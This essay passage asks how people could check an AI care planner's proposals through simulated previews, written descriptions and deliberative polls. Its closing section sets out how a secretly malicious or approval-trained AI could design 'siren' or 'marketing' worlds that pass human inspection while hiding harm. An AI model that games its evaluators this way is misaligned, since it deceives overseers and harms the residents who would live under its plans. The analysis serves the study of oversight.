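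The Boris case is better evidence. In Weijers's breakdown, clearer wording raised acceptance by 16 points over Nozick's version, choosing for a stranger raised it by another 12, and removing the status quo added 12 more. So bias and confusing details probably account for many of the refusals. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes how hedonists go further and infer from results like these that there is no widespread intuition against hedonism.

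Rowland's result makes that hard to accept. When the two lives were equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose the real one. In Weijers's scenario, Boris would have a much more enjoyable life in the machine, so someone who values both pleasure and reality could reasonably advise him to choose it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes two objections to Rowland's study. The weaker one is that participants had no "equally good" option. They did explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. The stronger objection is that participants may value reality only slightly and still choose it. Suppose you think there is a probability p that reality matters in itself, and that it would be worth r if it did. With happiness equal, the real life has an expected advantage of p × r, which is positive unless you are certain that reality doesn't matter in itself. Even someone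 who is 99% sure of hedonism should therefore choose the real life, since they give up no happiness by doing so. Philosophers call this the freebie problem.

Weijers's later experiment suggests that much of reality's appeal comes from the people in it. When family and friends were still outside, 58% of participants stayed out of the machine, even though it offered enhanced versions of the same people. Only 32% stayed out when their family and friends had all gone. A hedonist can explain some of this difference, since people would also be less happy in a world without their family.

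The wording also has a large effect on people's answers. According to the encyclopedia, when Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill in 2018, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. But the pill leaves people's perception of the world intact, so those who take it give up feelings that fit their circumstances, not contact with reality. In Weijers's test of Nozick's version, about a third of those who refused had ignored the scenario's rules, for example by worrying that the machine might break down.

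Philosophers' judgments about the experience machine are no safer to rely on than other people's. In the 2020 survey reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 77% of 1,642 philosophers would refuse the machine and 13% would enter. But Guido Löhr found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than laypeople across versions of the case. Among those who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople misread or resisted the scenario.

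### What might be missing from Nora's life

Roger Crisp proposed a comparison that doesn't ask anyone to choose. In Hawkins's telling, Molly lives a wonderful hundred years in the real world. Her twin, Polly, goes into a machine at birth and has the same experiences, moment for moment. Is Molly's life better for her than Polly's is for Polly? An experientialist has to say no, but many people are inclined to say yes. Attachment to their present lives and doubts about the technology can't explain that answer. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that morality explains it. Molly helps real people, so her life is more admirable, and we may mistake this for its being better for her.

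If Polly is worse off, it could be because the facts of her life are not what she wants them to be, or because she doesn't know them. Hawkins (2015), in *Well-Being*, shows how these explanations differ. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) sums up desire theories as the view that well-being is a matter of getting what you want. On that view, Nora is worse off if she wants a human friend and Leonard is a machine, even if she never finds out. If knowledge is what counts, she is worse off because she is mistaken about him.

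A developer would have to repair each of these faults differently. Telling Nora the truth would give her knowledge but still leave her without a human friend. Asking residents beforehand whether they would mind a mechanical friend would also be worthwhile. If Nora would be happy with one, a desire theory may give no reason to object to Leonard. The experience machine raises the same difficulty for desire theories, since some people do want to plug in. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) questions the conventional view that these theories escape Nozick's objection.

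Other philosophers doubt that something Nora never notices could harm her. Shelly Kagan argued that a benefit has to make a difference to the person who receives it, and that because a person is only a mind and a body, well-being can improve only through changes in one or the other. The same reasoning applies to harms. If Nora's afternoons stay the same, the fact that Leonard is a machine changes neither her mind nor her body, so on this view it doesn't harm her.

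Hawkins finds Kagan's premise about benefits most plausible when someone never learns of an event. If you secretly arrange something a stranger wants and she never hears about it, it seems odd to say that you benefited her. The premise is less convincing when the good is knowledge, which connects a person to the world. Even on Kagan's view, a preview can leave something out if effects on the body count. For example, a sedative could damage Nora's liver without causing any symptoms before she dies of something else.

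The experience requirement says that anything good or bad for a person must enter their experience. L. W. Sumner's theory accepts this for what is good for a person but not for what is bad, because it defines well-being as happiness that doesn't depend on false information or on values that are not the person's own. Someone can therefore be worse off than they think, but not better off. If that is right, an accurate preview of a way of life sets an upper limit on how well the people living it are doing. A miserable preview is enough to show that they live badly, but a happy one doesn't show whether their happiness depends on false information.

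Ordinary opinion seems to fall between the extremes. In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues asked people to rate a painter's life while varying how happy he was, whether he had wanted to paint, and how much he achieved. All three affected the ratings, happiness especially. They also describe experiments by Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron about a cheerful man whose family and friends secretly despised him. People judged his life mainly by how he felt, but the deception mattered more when they were asked whether he had a "good life" than whether he was "happy". For the care planner, this suggests that a preview covers much of what people care about, but that they would still want to know about Leonard.

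### One preview for two homes

Ruth can't learn from the preview which Leonard Nora would have. In the simulation both Leonards are software, so a developer could use the same file for both homes. If Ruth's verdict depends only on what she experiences, she must be equally likely to approve either home.

In terms of the error rates in the first section, approval then multiplies the odds that a specification is sound by 1, which leaves them unchanged. As an invented example, suppose that 60 of 100 specifications are honest and 40 deceive residents without their ever suspecting it. If judges approve 90% of pleasant previews, they approve 54 honest specifications and 36 deceptive ones, so 60% of the approved specifications are honest, the same share as before. If a description mentions the deception and judges then approve only a quarter of the deceptive specifications, they approve 10 of them,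 and the honest share rises to 84%. Better graphics or a longer stay could not change the result for the preview.

Leonard is one of several things that a resident might never notice.

| What differs | What Nora experiences | What a description could state |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | A nurse tells her that her son rang while she was asleep | Staff invent calls from relatives |
| Real relationships | Leonard is pleased to see her | Leonard is a machine |
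| People elsewhere | The garden is lovely | The planner paid for it by closing a home in the next county |
| Events after her death | Staff promise to give her letters to her granddaughter | Staff throw residents' letters away |

Each description takes one sentence. A description helps only if its writer knows the fact and is willing to disclose it, and a planner that lies to Nora might lie to Ruth as well. Ruth could also experience an afternoon as the technician who services Leonard, instead of as Nora. But someone would have to know to choose the technician's afternoon, and anyone who knew that could tell her the fact instead.

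Real deceptions are also less perfect than philosophers' examples. Leonard might repeat a story too often, and a long preview might reveal this if the simulation reproduced the real machine's faults. But the preview becomes less useful as the planner gets better at deception, when people most need to detect it.

A hedonist would not see the identical previews of Nora's afternoons as a defect. If only pleasure and pain make her life better or worse, the two Leonards are equally good for her, and a method that treats them alike is correct. On this view, the broken promise about her letters doesn't harm her either. The hedonist might still forbid lying because residents who found out would be upset, or because an AI that deceives people is dangerous. The closed home matters on any view that counts other people's feelings, since the people who lived there have had to move, but Nora's week doesn't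 include their experiences.

A developer who relies on previews alone therefore sides with the hedonist in a philosophical dispute, perhaps without noticing. Ruth can do better without settling the dispute. The freebie problem weakened Rowland's experiment, but she can take a good rule from it. If two homes would feel the same and one is honest, even a small chance that honesty matters in itself is a reason to choose the honest one, though she needs a description to know which one that is.

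Descriptions and previews could also lead to opposite verdicts about a whole future. The encyclopedia reports a 2021 study by Inglis that asked participants at a Chinese university to imagine a world where every sentient being is plugged into a machine that provides constant pleasure, without virtual reality. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future to aim for. A judge who spent an hour in such a machine might well approve of it. A hedonist would trust that preview more than the description, but Nozick would not.

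### Whether the judge should know

Nozick's machine makes people forget that they plugged in, so that knowing the truth doesn't spoil their pleasure. No developer can do this to Ruth today, but one could still hide the truth from her by staging the week in a real building with actors and telling her it was a working home.

If Ruth knows she is in a preview, she knows that a fall can't break her hip and that she will be home on Sunday. She may not bother to make friends with Leonard, because she takes him for software whichever home she is visiting. Her reactions still have some value. In the virtual footbridge dilemma, people's hearts beat faster although nobody was in danger. Her impressions of noise, food and waiting probably carry over fairly well to the real home, but her trust, grief and fear for her safety probably carry over less well.

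If she doesn't know the home is staged, her reactions may be closer to a resident's, but the developer has deceived her to find out whether the home is acceptable. It would help if she agreed beforehand to several visits, one of them staged, and to being told the truth afterwards. She would still need a way to leave that works even when she thinks the home is real, and the actors would have to let her go as soon as she asked.

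A complete illusion would require much more. To believe that she was an 85-year-old resident, Ruth would have to forget most of her own life and remember someone else's. Christopher Belshaw raised a similar worry about Nozick's machine, which must alter people's minds to make extraordinary experiences seem natural without turning them into someone else. According to the encyclopedia, the thought experiment implies that the same person survives, so readers should accept that. A developer can't just assume the same about Ruth, because a verdict from someone with neither her memories nor her values wouldn't be hers.

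Status quo bias affects both kinds of judge. A judge who has just left her own home may reject a good one because it isn't hers, while one who has lived for months in a simulation she believes is real may not want to leave it, like De Brigard's imagined millionaires. The Boris experiment suggests a remedy in which the judge spends equal time in two candidate homes, neither of them hers, and then chooses for a stranger.

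A developer should also be careful about who volunteers. In Weijers's 2018 survey, people who were more interested in virtual reality were more willing to enter the machine, as were people who had felt depressed during the previous week. Weijers explored many possible predictors without correcting for multiple comparisons, so either link could be due to chance. If the link with virtual reality is real, a panel of virtual-reality enthusiasts would be unusually tolerant of illusions.

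### The people in the simulation

A preview of a bad home has to include frightened residents. If the simulation is detailed enough to make them conscious, their fear is real, and the developer has caused the suffering that the preview was supposed to prevent. Bostrom calls this sort of wrong "mind crime". He worried that a superintelligent AI might create huge numbers of conscious simulated people, for instance to learn about human psychology, and destroy them when they were no longer useful.

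The harm could be large even for a care planner. If a developer previews 100 specifications, 40 of them faulty, and each preview simulates 30 residents for a week, the faulty ones add up to 1,200 resident-weeks, or about 23 years of life in bad homes. Longer stays and repeated runs would add more. Unlike Ruth, the simulated residents did not agree to their week and cannot leave. Switching them off on Sunday evening may also wrong them.

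If the simulated residents are not conscious, nobody suffers, but the preview misrepresents the outcome, because the real home would contain thirty people with feelings and only Ruth has feelings in the simulated one. This need not mislead her, any more than a film misleads its audience because the actors aren't really ill. She needs the simulated residents to behave as the real ones would. She then has to infer feelings from actions, as she would in a real home.

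The more accurately a preview predicts people's behaviour, the more of the human mind it may need to simulate. A simple script can show a resident crying at night, but to predict whether she will still be crying in March, the developer may need a model of her fears, memories and hopes. No accepted test shows at what point such a model would begin to feel anything, so making the preview more accurate could also make it more harmful.

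Misrepresentation becomes serious when the judge doesn't know whether the real inhabitants would be conscious. Bostrom also imagined a technologically splendid future with nobody conscious in it. A preview of that future could be full of laughing crowds, and a judge walking among them might approve. Even the hedonist would object to the real future, because its crowds would feel no pleasure. A description could state that the inhabitants were machines, but perhaps nobody would know whether they felt anything.

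For the care home, the developer can avoid much of the problem. Actors can play residents in distress, and they can consent, rest and go home. Simple characters are enough for a scene about the lunch queue. The developer can also use a description to tell Ruth that a quarter of residents lie awake afraid, without making anyone afraid, but she will have to imagine those nights herself.

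## Approval by groups and deliberative polling

So far Ruth has judged the care planner alone, but its homes affect many other people. Nora would live in one, her son would visit, a nurse would work there at night, and taxpayers would help pay for it. A group may catch mistakes that Ruth would miss, and people affected by a decision have a claim to take part in it.

### What more judges add

In the invented figures from the first section, a judge who reads a description approves 90% of sound specifications and 40% of faulty ones. If nine such judges vote independently and the majority decides, they approve nearly all the sound specifications and 27% of the faulty ones. With 101 judges, they approve about 2% of the faulty ones. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem.

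The theorem assumes that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. If a subtle fault fools 60% of judges, a majority of nine will approve it 73% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If all 101 read the same page about the sensor home, and the page leaves out the silence, they will probably all make the same mistake.

Adding more judges also can't settle a disagreement about what people want. A daughter may prefer a locked front door and her father an open one, even though both understand what the door does. A hundred people like Ruth would not represent either of them. The group has to include people in different positions, and they need a way to listen to each other.

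### How a deliberative poll works

The best-studied method is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. An ordinary poll records opinions that people often haven't thought much about, since one voice among millions is unlikely to change anything. A deliberative poll tries to find out what people would think if they had time, good information and somebody to argue with. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure:

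1. The organisers draw a stratified random sample, choosing people at random within categories so that the sample resembles the population.
2. Participants answer a questionnaire before they see any material.
3. They receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee with differing views checks it beforehand for balance and accuracy.
4. The organisers divide them at random into small groups. Moderators make sure that the group covers the competing arguments, but keep their own opinions to themselves.
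5. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and the experts answer in front of everyone.
6. Participants answer the same questionnaire again, in private.
7. A control group answers both questionnaires without a briefing or discussion.

The effect of deliberation is the participants' change in opinion minus the control group's, which shows how much opinion would have changed anyway. Participants don't have to reach an agreement, and the result is the second set of answers.

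The discussion seems to matter a good deal. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts of the process separately, and people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. A judge who only reads the page about the care home may therefore get less out of it than one who also discusses it with a night nurse. But these results measure only how much people changed their minds, not whether their verdicts improved.

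### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States met in Dallas for America in One Room, and all but three stayed to the end. Participants spent a long weekend discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Another 844 people served as the control group.

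The two main parties were extremely polarised at the start on 26 of the proposals. At least 15% of each party had chosen the most extreme rating, at opposite ends of the scale, and most other members with an opinion leaned towards their party's end. Some of the largest changes were on these proposals.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
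| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

The parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and the change was significant compared with the control group on 20. Participants also came to like the other party more. Democrats' warmth rating for Republicans rose from 19.5 to 32.6, while it fell from 21.8 to 21.1 in the control group. Deliberation therefore accounts for a rise of 13.8 points.

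Most of the change in policy views did not last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen to 4.01 ten months later, reversing about 70% of the shift. Across all five topics, there seems to be no long-term effect relative to the control group.

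Voting intentions still differed a year later. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among participants, compared with 4 points in the control group. The participants had started out somewhat more liberal and better educated, which explains part of the gap. But a statistical model that accounted for people's starting views still predicted too few Biden voters among participants near the middle of the scale. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a lasting rise in political engagement, since participants also followed the campaign more closely and knew more about politics.

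They also argue that fading opinions don't undermine a public consultation, because people's judgement is most useful when the arguments are fresh, and afterwards they forget things and go back to their usual friends and news. This argument works well for a law that a parliament can amend next year, but it is weaker for an AI that will be hard to switch off, because residents will live under the planner long after the weekend. As with Ruth's verdicts, the developer should ask the group again some months later, and wait if the answer has reversed.

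### What people have been asked about AI

Companies and universities have consulted groups of people about how AI should behave. In an early example, Collective Constitutional AI (2023), Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reviews such projects at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

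Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine (2024) used AI to run the discussion, turning people's private opinions on topics such as immigration and the minimum wage into a statement for the whole group. Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Townhall*, point out that participants had probably come across these topics before. But a panel judging a care home designed by an AI would first have to learn about the home.

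Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has run several deliberative polls on AI. Meta sponsored the first in 2023, and its *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) reports that opinions changed by up to 20.5% on some questions. In October 2024, nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) lists a control group of 1,033.

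Participants in that forum judged 19 policy proposals. They wanted users to choose actively whether an agent remembers their past behaviour, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab. They were more willing to let an agent help with a real-life relationship if the other person knew about it. Deliberation reduced agreement with the claim that people will feel less lonely with AI.

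In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as housing and health care. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports a sample of 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with separate control groups. A random sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the Colorado sample could show only large differences.

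A month later, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a forum backed by six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them, instead of guessing from their location or language.

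OpenAI came closest to checking an actual value specification, its Model Spec, which is a written document about how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each looked at 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

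The 80% may overstate how well the document matches people's views. The participants never read it, and the model that applied it had learned from data about human preferences. Where the wording was vague, the model may have relied on what people usually like. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced the rankings.

| Exercise | What people judged | Did they deliberate together? |
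|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Principles | No, they voted online |
| Habermas Machine, 2024 | Statements of a group's opinion | Only through the AI |
| Stanford and Meta forum, 2024 | Principles for AI agents | Yes |
| Poll on Colorado's AI law, 2025 | Legal rules | Yes |
| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | Principles for AI agents | Yes |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | Examples of answers | No |

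None of these groups judged an outcome. People might approve a care planner's principle that staff may keep residents indoors when it is dangerous outside, and also approve every example they see, such as keeping in a man with a bad hip when the path is icy. But if the planner finds some danger on most days, the outcome is that the man doesn't go outside for months. OpenAI mentions a related limitation, that its participants judged each difference in behaviour on its own, without weighing one principle against another.

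### Objections to group verdicts

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to make groups more extreme. If most members lean the same way, they mainly hear arguments for that side, and also shift their positions to fit in. Through discussion, a panel of worried relatives could come to favor more and more locks.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll removes both causes, because the briefing is balanced, the groups are mixed and the final answers are confidential. In Dallas, the people who had started at opposite extremes moved closer together on all 26 polarised proposals. The participants also changed significantly more than the control group on all 26. This comparison is needed because someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or move down, so part of the change would happen without any discussion. The parties moved significantly closer on only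 five of the other 21 proposals.

Deliberation can also harden opinions. *Reflecting on the boundaries of the demos* describes an online experiment in which almost 300 Germans considered political rights for foreigners. Deliberation made participants more sceptical of these rights, especially those who already had negative views. Participants also used a wider range of arguments and reasoned in more complex ways. So a panel might discuss the care home carefully and still end up further apart. That isn't necessarily a failure, because the discussion may have revealed real disagreements that people hadn't noticed.

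Control of the briefing is a harder problem. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. Outside academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing for the industry-wide forum. These checks help more with slanted wording than with the choice of questions. The 2024 forum asked how AI agents should provide proactive, personalised experiences, which assumes that they should. OpenAI also chose the prompts for its exercise and says this choice shaped the feedback.

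Participants can partly correct an incomplete briefing by asking questions. Hausladen and colleagues tested material about a street redesign, which was modelled on official documents from the Swiss city of Lausanne and did not mention costs. When participants could question an AI about the project, funding was the most common concrete concern. Somebody on a care panel would surely ask what the home costs, and probably how many staff work at night, but fewer would think to ask whether Leonard is a machine.

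Who takes part also matters. The Dallas event included no undocumented immigrants because every participant was a registered voter, though many had family or acquaintances who were undocumented. A panel on the care planner would have a similar gap because residents with advanced dementia couldn't follow the discussion, and someone else would have to speak for them.

Finally, companies can ignore the result. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that came out of its exercise, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. The more authority a rule has in the Model Spec, the less likely public input is to change it. OpenAI also did not ask the participants whether the final wording was what they meant. Meta promises periodic updates on how its forums affect its decisions, but this doesn't commit it to following the forums' conclusions.

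One argument against making public input binding is that people ranking individual answers can't see certain risks. OpenAI gives the example of a permissive rule that would allow mass manipulation. This is a reason to have experts draft the rules, but a public panel could still have the same yes-or-no power over them as Yudkowsky's Last Judge. None of the exercises on AI gave people that power, so they were only consultations.

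### Residents, relatives, staff and taxpayers

Suppose the planner proposes to lock the front door at six and replace two of the three night staff with sensors. The developer invites 25 residents, 25 relatives, 25 staff and 25 taxpayers with no other connection to the home. They vote, spend a weekend discussing the plan and vote again. These results are invented:

| Group | Approve before | Approve after |
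|---|---|---|
| Residents | 7 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Relatives | 20 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| Staff | 10 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Taxpayers | 21 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Everyone | 58 of 100 | 46 of 100 |

The relatives had thought mainly about falls until a resident told them what the evenings were like. A night nurse explained that most alarms are false and that one person can't answer two bells at once. The taxpayers learned that the savings were smaller than they had expected. A majority had supported the plan at first, but a majority now opposed it, although nobody had spent an hour in the new home.

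The verdict also depends on how the developer counts the votes. If each group has equal weight, the plan fails by 46 to 54. If each group's weight matches its share of the population, taxpayers decide almost everything and the plan passes with about 64%. If every group has to agree, the residents and staff block it. Deliberation doesn't determine which rule is fair, so the developer should choose one before anyone votes.

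An ordinary random sample would include very few of the people most affected. If one adult in 200 lives in a care home, a sample of 500 would have two or three residents. If the sample were divided into about 38 groups of 13, at least 35 groups would probably discuss care homes without a resident present. The developer should therefore invite extra residents, who can also give the kind of testimony that predicted other people's experiences well in earlier studies.

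In a preview, Ruth would live as a resident for a week and find out how long an evening feels behind a locked door, which a resident may find hard to put into words. But she wouldn't learn why relatives want the door locked or what the third nurse would cost. In a discussion she could hear everyone present give their reasons, including some she would never have thought of, but she would have to imagine their lives.

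Muradova (2020), in *Seeing the Other Side*, argues that deliberation makes people more reflective partly because they imagine other people's experiences and feelings. The evidence comes from interviews and surveys at the Irish Citizens' Assembly and from a laboratory experiment. Muradova stresses the value of including diverse views and combining factual arguments with personal stories. A preview could help people imagine others' experiences more accurately, at least those of residents and staff. It would be less useful for the taxpayer than a sentence stating the amount, because the simulated week would be ordinary except for slightly lower pay.

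### Looking behind the veil

A preview may also undo an agreement that depended on people not knowing the outcome. The philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1971 that people should choose the rules of society behind a "veil of ignorance", as if they did not know which position in it they would occupy. Someone who might be rich or poor has a reason to choose rules that are fair to both. The backers of a powerful AI are behind a partial veil as long as they don't know whom its plans will favour. Bostrom worried that a preview would show them and make them less willing to defer to the AI.

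In an invented example, two towns jointly commission the care planner. They know its plan will be worth 10 to one town and 4 to the other, perhaps because only one gets the new building, but not which town will get which. Without the planner, each town has 5. Before they see the plan, each has an even chance of either result and expects 7 on average, so both agree to go ahead. If they see the plan first, the town that would get 4 pulls out, and both end up with 5.

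Grace replied that the costs and benefits here are wildly out of proportion. If an AI might destroy the world, nobody should give up an effective check on it just because the check might lead some sponsors to demand a bigger share. The example supports this. Suppose a faulty planner would cost each town 100, and that looking at the plan always wrecks the deal. Let f be the chance that the planner is faulty. Going ahead without looking is worth

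7(1 − f) − 100f

to each town, and this falls below 5 once f exceeds about 2%. So even if looking is certain to end the partnership, the towns should look unless they are very confident in the planner. If the worst that can happen is a loss of 5 instead of 100, f has to exceed about 17%, and Bostrom's worry carries more weight.

Grace also suggested replacing some of the lost veil with deliberate randomness. The towns could agree to let a coin toss decide which of them gets the better half, and then look at the plan to check for faults. Each would then expect 7 again. This works for a building, which is worth about the same to both towns, but not for a disagreement about values. If one town thinks that people with early dementia should be free to walk to the shops and the other thinks this is neglect, a coin toss won't reconcile either town to losing.

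The towns could instead stay behind the veil while a panel of residents looks at the plan and, like the Last Judge, reports only yes or no. But the towns would then have approved a plan they hadn't seen, which makes their taxpayers' consent less meaningful.

### Previews from a randomly assigned position

A developer could try to recreate Rawls's veil inside the simulation. Each judge would draw a position by lot, live a week as that resident, relative or nurse, then discuss the home with judges who had drawn other positions. Unlike Ruth's stay as an ordinary resident, this would give the panel first-hand knowledge of the home from several positions.

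Lots can easily miss the person who is worst off. Suppose the home has thirty residents and keeps one of them in a locked room. If each of 13 judges independently draws a resident at random, the chance that at least one of them gets the locked room is

1 − (29/30)^13 = 36%.

Nearly two-thirds of panels would have no member who had experienced it. As with the night without a nurse, the developer should deliberately include the rare, bad positions and tell the panel how rare they are.

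The panel would also have to decide how much weight to give the man in the locked room. If 29 residents have a well-being of +3 and he has −20, the average is still +2.2. The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being anyone should choose the society with the highest average, which might favour this home. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would give priority to the worst-off position, which counts against the home. A week in the locked room would make the −20 much more vivid, but it can't show whether Harsanyi or Rawls is right.

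Assigning positions may also turn judges into advocates. The judge who spent a week as the night nurse might arrive at the discussion caring mainly about night shifts. This would distort a single judge's view, but could be useful in a group, as long as each position has somebody to argue for it. Judges would still experience their positions only briefly, and the one assigned to be a nurse would feel a nurse's fatigue without having her training.

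### Trials with immersive media

Studies have so far tested parts of this procedure. *Virtual Reality as a Tool for Political Decision-Making?* (2022) describes an experiment with 179 people, almost all students in Zurich. They read a short text about a proposal to spend public money on a Hyperloop, an ultrafast transport system, and divided 100 points between yes and no. They then either read more or took a ride from Zurich to Geneva in virtual reality. Both the additional reading and the ride included five arguments, either all for the proposal or all against it.

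After the short text, both groups gave "yes" about 52 points. Support was about 53 among those who then read arguments for the Hyperloop and 37 among those who read arguments against it. In virtual reality, support was 65 with the arguments for and 58 with the arguments against. The ride increased support even when it included the arguments against, and the gap between the two versions shrank from 16 points to 7, which was no longer significant. One reason may be that the team left accidents and other frightening events out of the negative version to protect participants. They also found ideas such as unequal service for town and country difficult or impossible to show. Participants decided without any discussion, so the experiment doesn't show whether a sceptic in the group would have offset the ride's effect.

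Hausladen and colleagues added conversation, though with AI instead of other people. They showed 200 people a plan to replace parking spaces with trees, benches and bike lanes. Half read text with pictures, and the rest watched narrated 360-degree videos that took them along the street. Everyone could then talk to two chatbots, one that answered factual questions and one that encouraged them to consider different perspectives.

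The video group wrote more when asked what they remembered, 22 words on average instead of 16, and recalled more figures correctly. In conversation, 63% of them named particular people who would benefit from the new street, compared with 44% of the readers. This is modest evidence that immersive material helps people think concretely about others, which deliberation needs. However, a panel also has to notice who loses. Four participants were entirely hostile to the project, and the chatbot that encouraged reflection failed to get any of them to consider another view.

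The videos made no measurable difference to approval of the plan, which was 97% among those who watched them and 95% among those who read the text. Approval was so high in both groups that there was almost no room for a difference to appear. An earlier study that Hausladen and colleagues cite did involve a real decision, a local ballot on a park design in which 1,302 residents voted. Seeing the design in a headset made people more engaged and helped them remember more of it, but it did not make their memories more accurate or their decisions more confident, and it did not change the outcome of the ballot.

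No participants in these three studies lived through an outcome and then discussed it with others who had experienced it from a different position. Testing that would require a proposal that divides people, such as locking the door at six. Before their discussion, half of the panels would go through previews from assigned positions, and the other half would spend the same time with a good description and a few residents.

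## How a preview can be made to win approval

Most of the preview faults described so far are accidents, such as a wrong forecast, too short a week, or a judge who leaves in a good mood. But whoever makes the preview may also gain from its approval. A company wants to sell its care planner, and an AI trained on approval will do whatever earned approval in training. Even when everyone is honest, a developer who compares many plans and keeps the one judges like best is partly selecting for plans that flatter the judges.

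### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Stuart Armstrong (2014) imagines a superintelligent AI that is secretly malicious. Its makers allow it only to design future worlds and show them to people, and any world people approve comes about exactly as designed. The AI can then do harm only through its choice of worlds, so it would design a siren world, which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering.

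Siren worlds are possible because a judge's inspection criteria are far simpler than a world. These criteria include everything the judge uses to examine and rate a proposed world, including their values and ways of checking. Suppose Ruth, the judge from earlier sections, visits every room, counts the visitors and talks to two residents. A home can pass all these checks and be dreadful in every other respect. She could add more checks, but the search would then select homes that pass those too.

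Even without a malicious AI, a search through enough worlds will eventually find a siren world, if such worlds are possible. It may also find what Armstrong calls a marketing world, which hides no deliberate evil but is optimised to seem good. Good worlds would rarely score highest, because people who are really happy don't constantly show it to observers, whereas a world could be filled with puppets that smile on command.

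Armstrong therefore recommends searching less hard. People could choose at random among worlds they find acceptable, or take the first acceptable one, as a commenter suggested. They could also limit the search to realistic options. For example, 25 yes-or-no decisions about the future give about 33 million possible worlds, and he thinks a set that small is unlikely to include a marketing world. Limiting the search this way works only if none of the decisions involves switching on an AI that is itself trying to pass the inspection.

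### The best-looking of a thousand homes

A simple model shows when choosing the best-looking option is dangerous. Let V be a home's real value and e the judge's error, so that its apparent value is

S = V + e.

Suppose V and e are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances σV² and σe². The expected real value of a home that looks as good as S is then

E[V | S] = S × σV² / (σV² + σe²).

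The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between homes. If both variances are 1, it is one half. The best-looking of 1,000 homes will then score about 4.6 on average but be worth only about 2.3. A random home is worth 0, so choosing the winner still helps. Looking at more homes helps further, since the best-looking of a million would score about 6.9 and be worth about 3.4.

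One commenter on Armstrong's essay similarly objected that if a rough measure of value is the best available, the world that scores highest on it should on average be better than a random world that merely passes. Armstrong answered that looking good and being good compete for the same resources. In the model, this means V and e are no longer independent.

Suppose the planner can take nurses off the wards to greet visitors, so that each point of error lowers real value by half a point. If the error has a variance of 9, and the homes' values would otherwise have a variance of 1, the best-looking of 1,000 homes will score about 5.8 but be worth about −2.2. If the error's variance is only 1, the winner will still be worth about 2.2. The danger therefore depends on how much the planner can vary the error, as well as on how much real value each point of error removes.

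The model can also fail if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are independent of real value and have much heavier tails, then as the required score rises, the expected value of the options that reach it falls back to the average of all options. This happens because nearly all of those options reach the score through a huge error. If independent errors have light enough tails and real value has no upper limit, stricter selection can raise the expected value without limit.

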